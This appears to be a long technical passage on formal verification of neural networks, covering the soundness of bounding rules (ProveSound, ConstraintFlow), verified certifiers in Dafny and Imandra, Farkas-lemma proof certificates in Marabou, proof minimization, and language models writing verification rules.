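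Another objection is that certified networks are small. Some applications need only small ones, such as collision avoidance, where a network with 300 ReLUs is enough. Researchers have also begun trying verifiers on larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a problem set with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. It was outside the main track, which was reserved for problem sets that at least half of the teams had voted for.

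Randomised smoothing scales further by giving up part of the guarantee. It classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common label. A statistical argument then shows that, with high probability, this label stays the same within some distance of the input. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than the original network, and it works best when the limit is on the total size of a change rather than a box. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares a new method with smoothing on ImageNet. The most accurate competitors first clean the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The new method is less accurate than those but 9 to 12 times as fast.

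Size therefore still seriously limits proofs based on bounds. Even with 64 × 64 images and the smallest radius in the table, the best 1,000-class network is certified on only about one test image in seven.

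## Can a bounding rule be proved sound once for every network?

The earlier hand proofs cover every network made of affine maps and ReLUs, but practical verifiers need many more rules because they also handle operations such as max pooling, which outputs the largest of a group of values, and keep linear expressions for each neuron as well as intervals. Until recently, researchers who proposed such a rule also proved it sound by hand. Singh and colleagues point out that these proofs require expert knowledge of abstract interpretation, so few people can design new rules.

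### Programs that drift away from their proofs

A proof on paper covers the bounding rule but not the code that implements it. Libraries such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN are large programs, and their developers often trade some precision for speed. Singh and colleagues describe two such changes to DeepPoly. One stops back-substitution after two layers instead of continuing to the inputs. The other, taken from an existing implementation, stores and reuses linear bounds from earlier layers. With either change, the program computes bounds that the original proof doesn't cover, without warning the user. Reusing stored bounds, for example, is safe only if they also hold for the new query.

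Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) discovered, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, that a small numerical adjustment had broken a published certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier estimates how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. It repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the layer's weight matrix and its transpose, rescaling the vector each time to avoid overflow. A bug in the rescaling made the estimates far too small for layers with small weights.

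Tobler and colleagues exploited the bug by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's real sensitivity essentially unchanged. The certifier then certified 98.42 percent of 10,000 test digits as correctly classified and robust. For 8,682 of the certified digits, they found a change within the certified distance that altered the label.

### A rule short enough to check

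A solver can check a rule more easily if the rule is separate from the rest of the program. In 2024 Singh and colleagues introduced ConstraintFlow, a small language for writing rules this way. The whole DeepPoly analysis takes 13 lines in ConstraintFlow, compared with thousands in the existing C implementation.

A ConstraintFlow specification first declares which bounds each neuron carries and what they mean. For DeepPoly, these are the numbers l and u and the linear expressions L and U. They are declared to mean that the neuron's value n satisfies l ≤ n ≤ u and L ≤ n ≤ U, and every rule has to preserve these inequalities. The specification then gives one rule per operation and the order in which to apply the rules to the network.

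The ReLU rule has three cases. Here z is the input neuron with bounds l and u, and the last four columns give the bounds for the output neuron:

| Condition | New l | New u | New L | New U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | l | u | z | z |
| u < 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| otherwise | 0 | u | 0 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

For z1 in the example network, with bounds −2 and 2, the third row gives the numbers 0 and 2 and the expressions 0 and z1/2 + 1. The second expression is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. As written, the third row also covers l = u = 0, where the fraction is undefined. A ReLU with these bounds always outputs 0, so this case belongs in the second row.

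### A network with two neurons

The rule has to be sound in every network that contains a ReLU, and no formula can list the neurons of every network. Even with a fixed limit on size, a formula with a variable for every possible connection would be enormous, since 10,000 neurons allow about 100 million connections. ProveSound, the checker that Singh and colleagues published in 2025, includes only the neurons that the rule uses. It works in four steps:

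1. It creates a "symbolic network" that contains only the operation's input and output neurons. Their values and bounds are all variables.
2. If the rule refers to further neurons, it adds them, together with the assumption that their bounds hold.
3. It executes the rule on these variables, so that the new bounds are formulas instead of numbers.
4. It asks an SMT solver whether the new bounds can ever fail.

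The query always has the same form: if the old bounds hold, the network applies the operation and the rule computes the new bounds, then the new bounds hold. For an unstable ReLU, with output a and a prime on each new bound, the query is:

| Part of the query | Constraints |
|---|---|
| The old bounds hold | l ≤ z ≤ u and L ≤ z ≤ U |
| The network applies the operation | a = max(0, z) |
| This case of the rule applies | l < 0 < u |
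| The rule computes the new bounds | l′ = 0, u′ = u, L′ = 0, U′ = u(z − l)/(u − l) |
| Some new bound fails | a < l′ or a > u′ or a < L′ or a > U′ |

The last row negates the conclusion, so an "unsatisfiable" result proves this case of the rule. Since a is either 0 or z, it always lies between 0 and u, which rules out the first three failures. The two-case argument given earlier for the triangle rules out the fourth. As with the earlier ReLU query, the proof holds wherever the ReLU occurs.

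A faulty rule makes the query satisfiable. Suppose a developer forgets to subtract l in the numerator and writes U′ = uz/(u − l). With l = −2, u = 2 and z = 1, the output is 1 but the supposed upper bound is 0.5. The solver can return these numbers as a counterexample.

### Rules that use other neurons' bounds

In the ReLU query, L and U can each be a single variable because the rule doesn't use their internal structure. Some rules do, such as a faster but slightly less precise ReLU rule that Singh and colleagues describe. When z is always positive, the usual rule stores a ≤ z. The faster rule takes the upper expression of z and replaces each neuron in it with that neuron's own bound.

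To check this rule, ProveSound expands the variable *U* into an expression such as *r0 + r1·n1 + r2·n2*, where the coefficients are unknown and *n1* and *n2* are new neurons with their own bounds. As in back-substitution, the sign of each coefficient determines whether the rule inserts the neuron's upper or lower expression. The solver must then show that the resulting expression is at least *a* for every choice of coefficients. ProveSound assumes nothing about where *n1* and *n2* are in the network or how they are connected, so the proof doesn't depend on the architecture.

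This reduction is valid only if a proof about the symbolic network carries over to every real network within the size limits. Singh and colleagues proved by hand that it does. The method depends on their proof being correct, but nobody needs to repeat the proof for each new rule.

### The invariant for back-substitution

Back-substitution is harder to check because it is a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the network. ProveSound therefore requires the developer to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every step. When back-substitution computes an upper bound on a neuron n, the invariant is that the current expression e is at least n. In the earlier calculation for y, every expression from a1 + a2 to x1 + 2 is at least y throughout the box.

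ProveSound checks the invariant in two parts:

- **At the start:** The first expression for an affine neuron is the affine map itself, which equals n, so e ≥ n is true.
- **After one step:** Assume that e ≥ n for an expression with arbitrary coefficients. Because the step chooses upper or lower bounds by the sign of each coefficient, it can't make e smaller, so e ≥ n remains true.

If both checks succeed, ProveSound replaces the loop with a new expression that represents its result. It assumes that this expression satisfies the invariant and uses it in the query for the affine rule.

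The second check covers any single step, so the number of steps doesn't affect soundness. The invariant still holds if a developer ends back-substitution after two layers, so the first of the two speed-ups above is safe. ProveSound confirmed this automatically.

A badly chosen invariant can make a sound rule fail the check. For example, e = n is true at the start but usually false after the first ReLU, because the relaxation is looser than the function. A statement that is always true passes both checks but is too weak to prove anything about the final bound. For rules with back-substitution, a failed check therefore doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. The same applies to rules that call an external optimiser, since ProveSound assumes that the optimiser's answer meets a stated condition and doesn't examine the optimiser itself.

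### Testing ProveSound on seven certifiers

Singh and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 to check seven existing methods: IBP, DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope. ProveSound verified the correct rules and detected the faults in versions where the researchers had inserted random bugs. The times for DeepPoly were:

| Operation | Inputs to the operation | Seconds to prove the rule | Seconds to find an inserted bug |
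|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Maximum of two neurons | 2 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| Product of two neurons | 2 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| Affine map | up to 2,048 | 890 | 9.8 |
| Max pooling | up to 10 | 197 | 1,396 |

Proving the affine rule takes about 15 minutes, but a developer needs to do it only once, while a verifier must analyse every network and input box separately. Singh and colleagues also checked affine rules for layers of 32 to 8,192 neurons. A fully connected layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs has about 67 million weights. The bug results are weaker evidence than the proofs, because randomly inserted bugs may be easier to find than the mistakes experts make.

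ProveSound also made it easier to support new operations. Singh and colleagues wrote rules for five activation functions, including the absolute value, and ProveSound verified each in less than six seconds. In another experiment, they wrote the lower bound of an unstable ReLU as ((1 + s)/2)·z, where s can be any number from −1 to 1. The slope can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, so one check proves all the lower bounds α-CROWN chooses from sound.

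### What these proofs leave out

A check for 2,048 neurons covers a network with any number of layers, provided that none is wider, because the proof uses induction over layers. Some real layers are too wide even for the largest size tested. For example, the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, the image classifier mentioned earlier, has 25,088 inputs.

Sigmoid and tanh are missing because they contain exponentials. ConstraintFlow can express rules for them, but Singh and colleagues warn that checking those rules may be undecidable, meaning no algorithm could settle every such query. ProveSound also cannot check multi-neuron rules such as those in PRIMA, because a ConstraintFlow specification attaches bounds to each neuron separately. Singh and colleagues leave support for multi-neuron rules to future work, along with rules that treat an affine map and the ReLU after it as one operation.

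The most important thing the proof leaves out is the verifier's own code. ProveSound checks only the ConstraintFlow specification, so a bug in the thousands of lines of C that implement the same rule can go undetected. A newer compiler turns ConstraintFlow specifications into programs, so nobody has to translate them by hand. The trusted base, meaning the software and assumptions that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, then includes the compiler as well as ProveSound and Z3.

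### Proofs about the code itself

Tobler and colleagues avoided this gap by writing their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs, and Dafny uses Z3 to prove it. Dafny then compiles the same code into a program, so nobody has to translate the algorithm by hand.

Their certifier computes a limit on how fast each margin can change as the input moves, called a Lipschitz bound, rather than bounds on a box. The label stays the same within distance ε if every margin is larger than ε times its Lipschitz bound. The certifier finds this bound by working out how much each layer can stretch a difference between inputs and multiplying the results. A ReLU never increases such a difference, so it can be ignored. In the example network, the first layer and the output layer can each stretch a difference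 by √2. Their product is 2, so moving the input by a distance of 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2. This bound is exact because y = 2·x1 when both ReLUs are active.

The stretching factors have to be upper bounds. Leino and colleagues' method approaches the true factor from below, which makes it unsound even without the rescaling bug. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the factor from above, so stopping early loosens the bound but keeps it sound. For the first layer of the example network, Gram iteration gives 2, then 1.68, then 1.54, approaching √2 (about 1.41).

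The verified program certified 95.74 percent of 10,000 test digits at a distance of 0.3, while the unverified one certified 95.76 percent, so the verified version lost almost no precision. But the verified program supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.141, such a network was both correct and certified on 35.95 percent of the images. The best unverified result, for more advanced networks, was 78.1 percent. The proof also takes some standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as axioms that Dafny doesn't check.

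Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, used Dafny for a different part of a verifier. VeRAPAk cuts an input box into smaller boxes and passes them to other tools, which try to prove the property or find a counterexample. If the cutting procedure lost a piece of the original box, VeRAPAk could declare the property proved without examining every input. Davis and colleagues proved that:

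- cutting M coordinates into d parts each gives exactly d^M boxes;
- every new box lies inside the original one;
- no two new boxes overlap, except at their edges;
- the volumes of the new boxes add up to the original volume.

Together, these facts mean that the new boxes leave no gap of positive volume. The engine is about 100 lines of Dafny, and the statements needed for the proof bring the total to about 400. Dafny checks them in just over two minutes.

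Davis and colleagues also proved that VeRAPAk's main loop eventually stops, even if the other tools always return "unknown". The proof relies on the limited precision of computer numbers, which means a box can be halved only a finite number of times. For the example square, the limit is 150 halvings per coordinate. This could still produce more boxes than any computer could process, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the running time.

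The proof covers a Dafny model of VeRAPAk rather than the Python program that people run, whereas the proof of Tobler and colleagues' certifier covers the running program itself. The model also assumes that a sorting function from an external library works correctly. To compare the two versions, Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations of the proved properties. They had to allow for small rounding differences, so these tests could miss a very narrow gap between boxes.

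Proof assistants offer more freedom than ProveSound, because a person can supply arguments that a solver would not find. For example, the Lean theorem about computation graphs by George and colleagues holds for layers of any width. In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2025) gave two definitions of feed-forward networks in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, proved them equivalent and used them to verify properties of example networks. Their software can also import trained models from TensorFlow.js, a library for running networks in a web browser. However, such proofs take a lot of work. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Checking each verdict after the verifier has produced it, as a checker written in the Imandra proof system does, takes less work.

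### Letting a language model write the rules

Because ProveSound can reject unsound rules automatically, experts no longer have to write the rules. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write them in ConstraintFlow. A program first checks each proposed rule for syntax and type errors, and a second model tries to fix any errors found. ProveSound then tries to prove the rule sound. If it finds a counterexample, the next prompt includes the counterexample and a score for how far the bounds miss the true values.

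One test used HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. For inputs from −4 to 4, a Llama 4 model proposed x/8 + 1/2 as both the lower and the upper bound. At x = 3 the proposed upper bound is 0.875, which is below the function's value of 1. The lines (x + 3)/7 and (x + 4)/7 are sound lower and upper bounds on this range.

The score only guides the search, and no rule is accepted until the solver has proved it sound. A weak model can therefore waste time, but it can't make a correct solver accept an unsound rule. Gu and colleagues also prove that the search ends with a sound rule after finitely many rounds if each round lowers the score by at least a fixed amount. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will lower the score this much each round, so in practice they limit the number of attempts.

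GPT-5 wrote a sound HardSigmoid rule without a counterexample, while the other three models needed feedback. Gu and colleagues describe the rule as the first of its kind for DeepPoly, although Singh and colleagues had already verified one with ProveSound. For operations that already had a handwritten rule, GPT-5's rules were equivalent and certified the same share of images. Results for new operations varied widely, and a sound rule can still be of little use. On one network with the ELU activation function, the new rule certified only 14 percent of the correctly classified test digits.

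Z3 could not check the rules for ELU, sigmoid and GELU, an activation function common in language models. Another solver, dReal, can handle such functions by allowing a small numerical tolerance, and an earlier rule generator called LinSyn uses it. Gu and colleagues instead checked these three rules by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly says that the function never decreases, and so computes the numeric bounds by applying GELU to both ends of the input interval. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. For inputs between −3 and −0.5, the rule as described gives a lower bound of about −0.004 and an upper bound of about −0.154, and no number satisfies both.

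Testing might not reveal this mistake, because back-substitution that continues to the inputs uses only the linear bounds on each GELU, not these two numbers. A faster version that stopped at a GELU's output would use them, and could verify properties that are false.

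## How can one verdict be checked without trusting the verifier?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "proved" verdict can't be checked so simply. Proving the bounding rules sound removes one source of error, but a bug in the search or the solver can still lead to a false "proved". *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library that runs on several platforms, and calls verifying it directly close to infeasible.

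The verifier can output a certificate with each verdict, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm it. A bug in the verifier may produce a faulty certificate and leave the user without a proof, but a correct checker never accepts a certificate for a false property, so the user needs to trust only the checker.

### Farkas' lemma

Certificates for ReLU networks rely on a theorem about linear inequalities. Write a set of inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v is the vector of variables and each row of the matrix A, together with the matching entry of b, gives one inequality. Farkas' lemma states:

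- Av ≤ b has no solution exactly when some vector λ satisfies λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The vector λ holds one multiplier for each inequality. If we multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results, all the variables cancel, leaving "0 is at most a negative number".

A checker relies on only one direction of the lemma, that such a λ rules out every solution. To prove it, suppose some v satisfies Av ≤ b. The multipliers are not negative, so multiplying each inequality by its multiplier preserves it, and adding the results gives λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb. The left side is 0 because λᵀA = 0, but the right side is negative, a contradiction.

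The other direction guarantees that every unsolvable system has such a λ, so people who build verifiers know there is always a certificate to find. The checker doesn't rely on this guarantee. If it were false, some correct verdicts would have no certificate, but the check would still reject every false verdict.

Most constraints in a network query are equations and bounds on single variables. Isac and colleagues therefore adapt the lemma to systems of the form AV = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u. Their certificate has one multiplier per equation, which may be positive or negative. The checker adds up the multiplied equations to get one equation with 0 on the right. It then uses the interval rule for affine maps to compute the largest value the left side can take. If that value is negative, the left side can never be 0, so the system has no solution.

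### A complete certificate for y ≤ 2.5

Farkas' lemma covers only linear constraints, so it applies to a ReLU network once case splitting has removed enough of the ReLUs. The full certificate is a proof tree in which each branching point records a case split and each leaf holds the multipliers that refute one case.

For the property y ≤ 2.5, the query contains the negated property. Linear programming solvers work with inequalities that allow equality, so the query uses y ≥ 2.5 instead of y > 2.5. Refuting it proves y < 2.5, which is slightly more than the user asked for. The example network contributes three equations:

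- E1: x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
- E2: x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
- E3: a1 + a2 − y = 0

If the first ReLU is active, the split adds E4: z1 − a1 = 0. If the second is active, it adds E5: z2 − a2 = 0. An inactive ReLU needs no equation, because the split sets the upper bounds of z and a to 0.

The tree splits on z1 and then, only where z1 is active, on z2. When both ReLUs are active, adding all five equations cancels z1, z2, a1, a2 and x2 and leaves 2·x1 − y = 0. So y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. In the original form of the lemma, the multipliers are 1 for each of the five equations (each read as "left side ≥ 0"), 2 for x1 ≤ 1 and 1 for y ≥ 2.5. Adding the multiplied constraints gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5.

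The whole certificate fits in a table:

| Leaf | Multipliers | Sum of the equations | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 inactive | 1 for E3 | a1 + a2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z1 and z2 active | 1 for each of E1 to E5 | 2·x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z1 active, z2 inactive | 1 for each of E1, E3 and E4 | x1 + x2 + a2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

The leaf with z1 inactive uses the bound a2 ≤ 2, which follows from z2 ≤ 2 and the definition of ReLU. The verifier hasn't split on the second ReLU in that leaf, so no equation there implies the bound, and the certificate has to justify it separately as a lemma. Without the lemma, the verifier would have to split on z2 there too, and the tree would have four leaves.

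The multipliers don't have to be exact. If a rounding error turned the multiplier of E2 into 0.999 in the leaf where both ReLUs are active, the sum would be 1.999·x1 + 0.001·x2 + 0.001·z2 − y = 0. With z2 ≤ 2, the left side is at most −0.498, so it cannot equal 0 and the certificate is still valid.

### How Marabou records its reasoning

In 2022 Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou, a verifier that combines case splitting with the simplex method for linear programs. The simplex method repeatedly adds multiples of equations to other equations, so each equation it produces is a combination of the original ones. Marabou only has to keep track of the multipliers.

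Bound tightening makes this harder because a single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, each time using bounds it tightened earlier. Most of these steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction, and storing a proof of each would exhaust memory. Marabou instead stores two vectors of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector shows how to derive the corresponding bound directly from the original bounds and those that the splits introduced.

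When an equation yields a tighter bound, Marabou takes the vectors of the bounds it used, multiplies each by the variable's coefficient, adds them up and adds the multipliers of the equation itself. Here is the case with z1 active and z2 inactive, with the multipliers in the order E1, E2, E3, E4:

1. E1 gives z1 ≤ 1 + 1 = 2. The vector is (1, 0, 0, 0).
2. E4 gives a1 ≤ 2. Adding E4 to the vector for z1 gives (1, 0, 0, 1).
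3. E3 gives y ≤ 2 + 0 = 2. Adding E3 to the vector for a1 gives (1, 0, 1, 1).

The upper bound on y is now 2, below its lower bound of 2.5. Marabou subtracts the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's to get the certificate in the last row of the table. The lower bound's vector is zero because the query contains that bound.

A stored vector can prove a tighter bound than the one it was stored for. When both ReLUs are active, tightening bounds one step at a time gives a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2, so y ≤ 4. The vector stored for that bound is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), but it proves y ≤ 2 because x2 cancels when the checker adds the equations.

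Bounds that pass through an unsplit ReLU need lemmas. For a = ReLU(z), Marabou can use these rules:

- An upper bound on a is also an upper bound on z.
- A positive upper bound on z is also an upper bound on a.
- If the upper bound on z is 0 or less, then a has the upper bound 0.
- A positive lower bound on either variable is also a lower bound on the other.

A lemma records which rule Marabou applied and the vector that derives the bound the rule started from. For the lemma a2 ≤ 2, the vector is (0, 1, 0), which derives z2 ≤ 2 from E2. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list, so that list is part of the trusted base.

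### What the checker does

The checker walks through the tree from the root and performs four tasks:

1. It confirms that the root contains the constraints of the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the children are the active and inactive cases of a ReLU in the query. A tree that leaves out a case fails here.
3. In each child, it adds the equations and bounds of that case and checks any lemmas.
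4. At each leaf, it adds up the multiplied equations and confirms that the largest value of the left side is negative.

The checker does not search, choose where to split or even divide numbers, so it needs none of the heuristics that make a verifier fast.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, four properties for each of the 45 networks. Marabou reported 113 of them unsatisfiable. The proof trees for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves, or almost 13,000 per query. The check failed on 77 leaves in 16 queries. The researchers gave each of these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed within 20 seconds that it had no solution. The verdicts were therefore right, although some of the certificates contained errors, probably because of rounding.

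Producing the certificates made Marabou 5.7 percent slower on average. The researchers had switched off several bound-tightening components that could not yet produce proofs, so this figure doesn't include any time those components would have saved.

An SMT solver is far too slow to verify a whole network of this size, but the failed leaves suggest that it can be combined with a fast verifier, which splits the problem into leaves and passes the few doubtful ones to the solver.

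### A checker that comes with its own proof

A simple checker can still have bugs. Marabou's own checker is C++ code inside Marabou, and it uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. It therefore has some of the weaknesses that certificates are meant to guard against.

In 2025 Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, presented a checker with a proof of its soundness. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the program they proved correct is the one that runs. It also calculates with exact numbers of any length. Their theorem is:

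- If the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, then no assignment of values satisfies the query.

The proof is an induction over the tree. At a leaf, the theorem follows from the direction of Farkas' lemma proved above, whose proof takes nearly 200 lines in Imandra, including supporting lemmas. At a split, the proof must show that any solution of the parent's constraints also satisfies the constraints of at least one child. For a ReLU, this follows from its definition.

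This step is simpler if the encoding gives each ReLU an extra variable for the difference a − z, which is never negative. To make the ReLU active, the verifier sets this variable's upper bound to 0 instead of adding an equation such as E4. Every split then changes only bounds, so all leaves share the same equations.

The researchers tried the checker on certificates from two families of small networks, one that predicts vehicle collisions and one that steers a robot:

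| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's solving time (average) | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The proved checker took four to five times as long as solving the original query, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that it was slowed down by exact arithmetic and by lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. Better data structures might eliminate much of the delay.

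The test was also undemanding, because it left out the 50 certificates of 5 megabytes or more and the researchers switched off Marabou's ReLU lemmas. Their program includes code for checking these lemmas, but they had not yet proved that code sound. They describe the lemmas as key to larger problems, so the strongest guarantee was available only for networks that are easy to verify.

### Why certificates can become enormous

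The proof tree for a network with n unstable ReLUs can require up to 2^n leaves. A different format might give shorter proofs for many networks, but probably not for all. Isac and colleagues note that if every true property had a polynomial-size certificate checkable in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

Memory usually runs out long before the number of leaves approaches 2^n. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reran the ACAS Xu queries with a 16-gigabyte memory limit, and Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 when producing full certificates. Most of the stored data was lemmas that no leaf used.

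The remedy is to delete the lemmas that no leaf depends on. The signs of the coefficients at a leaf show which bounds the contradiction uses, and Marabou records the lemma or split that produced each bound. The procedure uses these records to mark every lemma the leaf depends on, directly or through other lemmas. Once the verifier has finished with a part of the tree, it deletes the unmarked lemmas there.

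The certificate can also omit a lemma if a leaf's sum stays negative without it. In the example leaf with z1 inactive, the sum is −0.5 with the lemma a2 ≤ 2. If the original query already had the looser bound a2 ≤ 2.3, the sum without the lemma would be −0.2, so the leaf wouldn't need the lemma. With an original bound of 2.6, the sum would be 0.1 and the lemma would have to stay. If a leaf uses several lemmas, the procedure drops them one at a time, starting with the one that contributes least, and stops when dropping the next would leave the sum no longer negative. This keeps the fewest lemmas possible for that leaf, but not necessarily for the whole tree, since another leaf may need a lemma that this one dropped. A variant first tries to drop the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas.

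As printed, the procedure also drops a lemma when removing it makes the sum exactly 0, which is no longer a contradiction. A checker would reject such a leaf, so this error could make a valid certificate invalid but could not cause the checker to accept a false property.

The results for ACAS Xu, with a limit of five hours per query, were:

| Method | Vectors per proof | Checking time | Proved | Out of memory | Out of time |
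|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lemmas kept | 302,021 | 66.4 s | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Unused lemmas removed | 59,231 | 8.7 s | 107 | 0 | 29 |
| Small contributions also dropped | 52,890 | 7.8 s | 104 | 11 | 21 |
| Lemmas with most dependencies dropped first | 53,145 | 8.2 s | 96 | 20 | 20 |

The sizes and checking times are averages over queries that every method solved. Removing unused lemmas accounts for most of the reduction, and it also produced the most proofs on these networks. The additional steps made the proofs a little smaller, but fewer queries were completed. Across six sets of problems, minimization shortened the proofs by 37 to 82 percent on average. The benefit was smallest for a wine classifier that mixes three kinds of activation function, where the number of proved properties fell from 163 to between 160 and 162.

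All these checks used Marabou's C++ checker. Minimization deals with lemmas, which the proved part of the Imandra checker doesn't cover. Isac and colleagues list extending it to lemmas as future work.

### Certificates for a smaller network

Another way to shorten a proof is to verify a smaller network that over-approximates the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate with two independent parts. The first proves the property for the smaller network, and the second proves that the smaller network can produce every output the original can. Together they prove the property for the original.

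The researchers apply this to CORA, a verification toolbox that removes neurons with similar bounds and puts their possible contribution into the next layer's biases, which become intervals. In the example network, CORA could remove a2 and use only its interval, [0, 2]. The output y would then lie anywhere between a1 and a1 + 2. Marabou can handle this as two inequalities in place of the equation E3:

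- y ≥ a1
- y ≤ a1 + 2

Since a1 ≤ 2, the smaller network satisfies y ≤ 4. This bound proves y ≤ 4.5 without any splits, but it is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5 because removing a2 also removes its connection to a1. When the bound is too loose, the method restores some neurons and tries again. It requests certificates only after a smaller network has passed, which avoids producing proofs for failed attempts.

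To check the part of the proof about the two networks, a checker compares their weights and recomputes the intervals of the removed neurons. It doesn't have to repeat CORA's choice of which neurons to remove. Elboher and colleagues presented this as work in progress in June 2025, before implementing it, so the expected savings in proof size had not yet been measured.

### Exact fractions, and bounds as certificates

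Two papers from December 2025 describe certificates made of exact fractions. In *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025), the solver can use floating-point arithmetic as long as it outputs its final multipliers as fractions, which the checker verifies exactly. The format is stricter than Marabou's because the variables have to cancel completely. The faulty multiplier of 0.999 above would therefore fail unless the solver also supplied multipliers for the bounds on x2 and z2 to absorb the error.

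Besides certificates that a system has no solution, Gokavarapu uses certificates that a system implies an inequality. The inequalities Av ≤ b imply cᵀv ≤ t if some λ ≥ 0 satisfies λᵀA = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ t. The bound of 3 that back-substitution found for the example network has such a certificate:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| y = a1 + a2 | 1 |
| a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 | 1 |
| a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 | 1 |
| z1 = x1 + x2 | 1/2 |
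| z2 = x1 − x2 | 1/2 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 |

Multiplying and adding gives y ≤ 3. A checker can confirm this without running back-substitution. The proof also requires the two ReLU lines to be valid, and they depend on the bounds −2 and 2 for z1 and z2, so a complete certificate must prove those bounds too.

Such certificates also work for properties whose bound the network reaches exactly. The property y ≤ 2 is true, but replacing its negation, y > 2, with y ≥ 2 gives a query with a solution, x = (1, 0), so no Farkas certificate can refute it. Proving y ≤ 2 directly in each leaf avoids this. For example, when both ReLUs are active, the five equations and twice the inequality x1 ≤ 1 together prove y ≤ 2.

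Gokavarapu also proves a limit on how large each leaf's certificate needs to be. If a system with d variables has no solution, some certificate uses at most d + 1 of its inequalities, however many the verifier has added. The example network has seven variables, so eight multipliers always suffice, and the leaf with both ReLUs active uses seven. For a network with 300 ReLUs, the limit is a little over 600. The theorem doesn't limit the number of leaves, which causes the exponential growth.

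### Branch-and-bound tools

A branch-and-bound verifier such as NeuralSAT could output only its finished tree of cases and let the checker solve the linear program at each leaf. The certificate would be much shorter, but the checker would need a linear programming solver, which is far more code to trust than a program that multiplies and adds.

Alternatively, the verifier can attach multipliers to every leaf. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives rules for such a verifier. The verifier may close a leaf by proving either that its constraints have no solution or that the property holds throughout that case. It may split a case into parts that together cover it, and it may merge bounds proved in every part into a bound on the whole case.

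The rules also cover learning from failed cases, which NeuralSAT and similar tools use to avoid repeating work. A certificate that refutes a case shows which splits it used, and no counterexample can satisfy all of those splits at once. In the example leaf with z1 active and z2 inactive, the certificate uses both splits. If the verifier has the lemma a1 ≤ 2, a shorter certificate can use E3 alone. E3 requires a1 + a2 − y = 0, but the left side is at most 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5. Because this certificate doesn't use the fact that z1 is active, it proves that no counterexample has z2 inactive, whatever the first ReLU does. The verifier can then skip every remaining case with z2 inactive. In a large tree, a certificate that uses few splits can rule out many cases.

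Gokavarapu proves the rules sound but only outlines experiments on problems from the verification competition, so it is still unclear how large such a verifier's certificates would be in practice.

### Steps that no certificate covers

Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording proofs. Isac and colleagues left this preprocessing outside the certificate, so checking the proof tree verifies the result only for the simplified query. When preprocessing settles a query by itself, Marabou outputs no certificate. This happened in tests of the Imandra checker.

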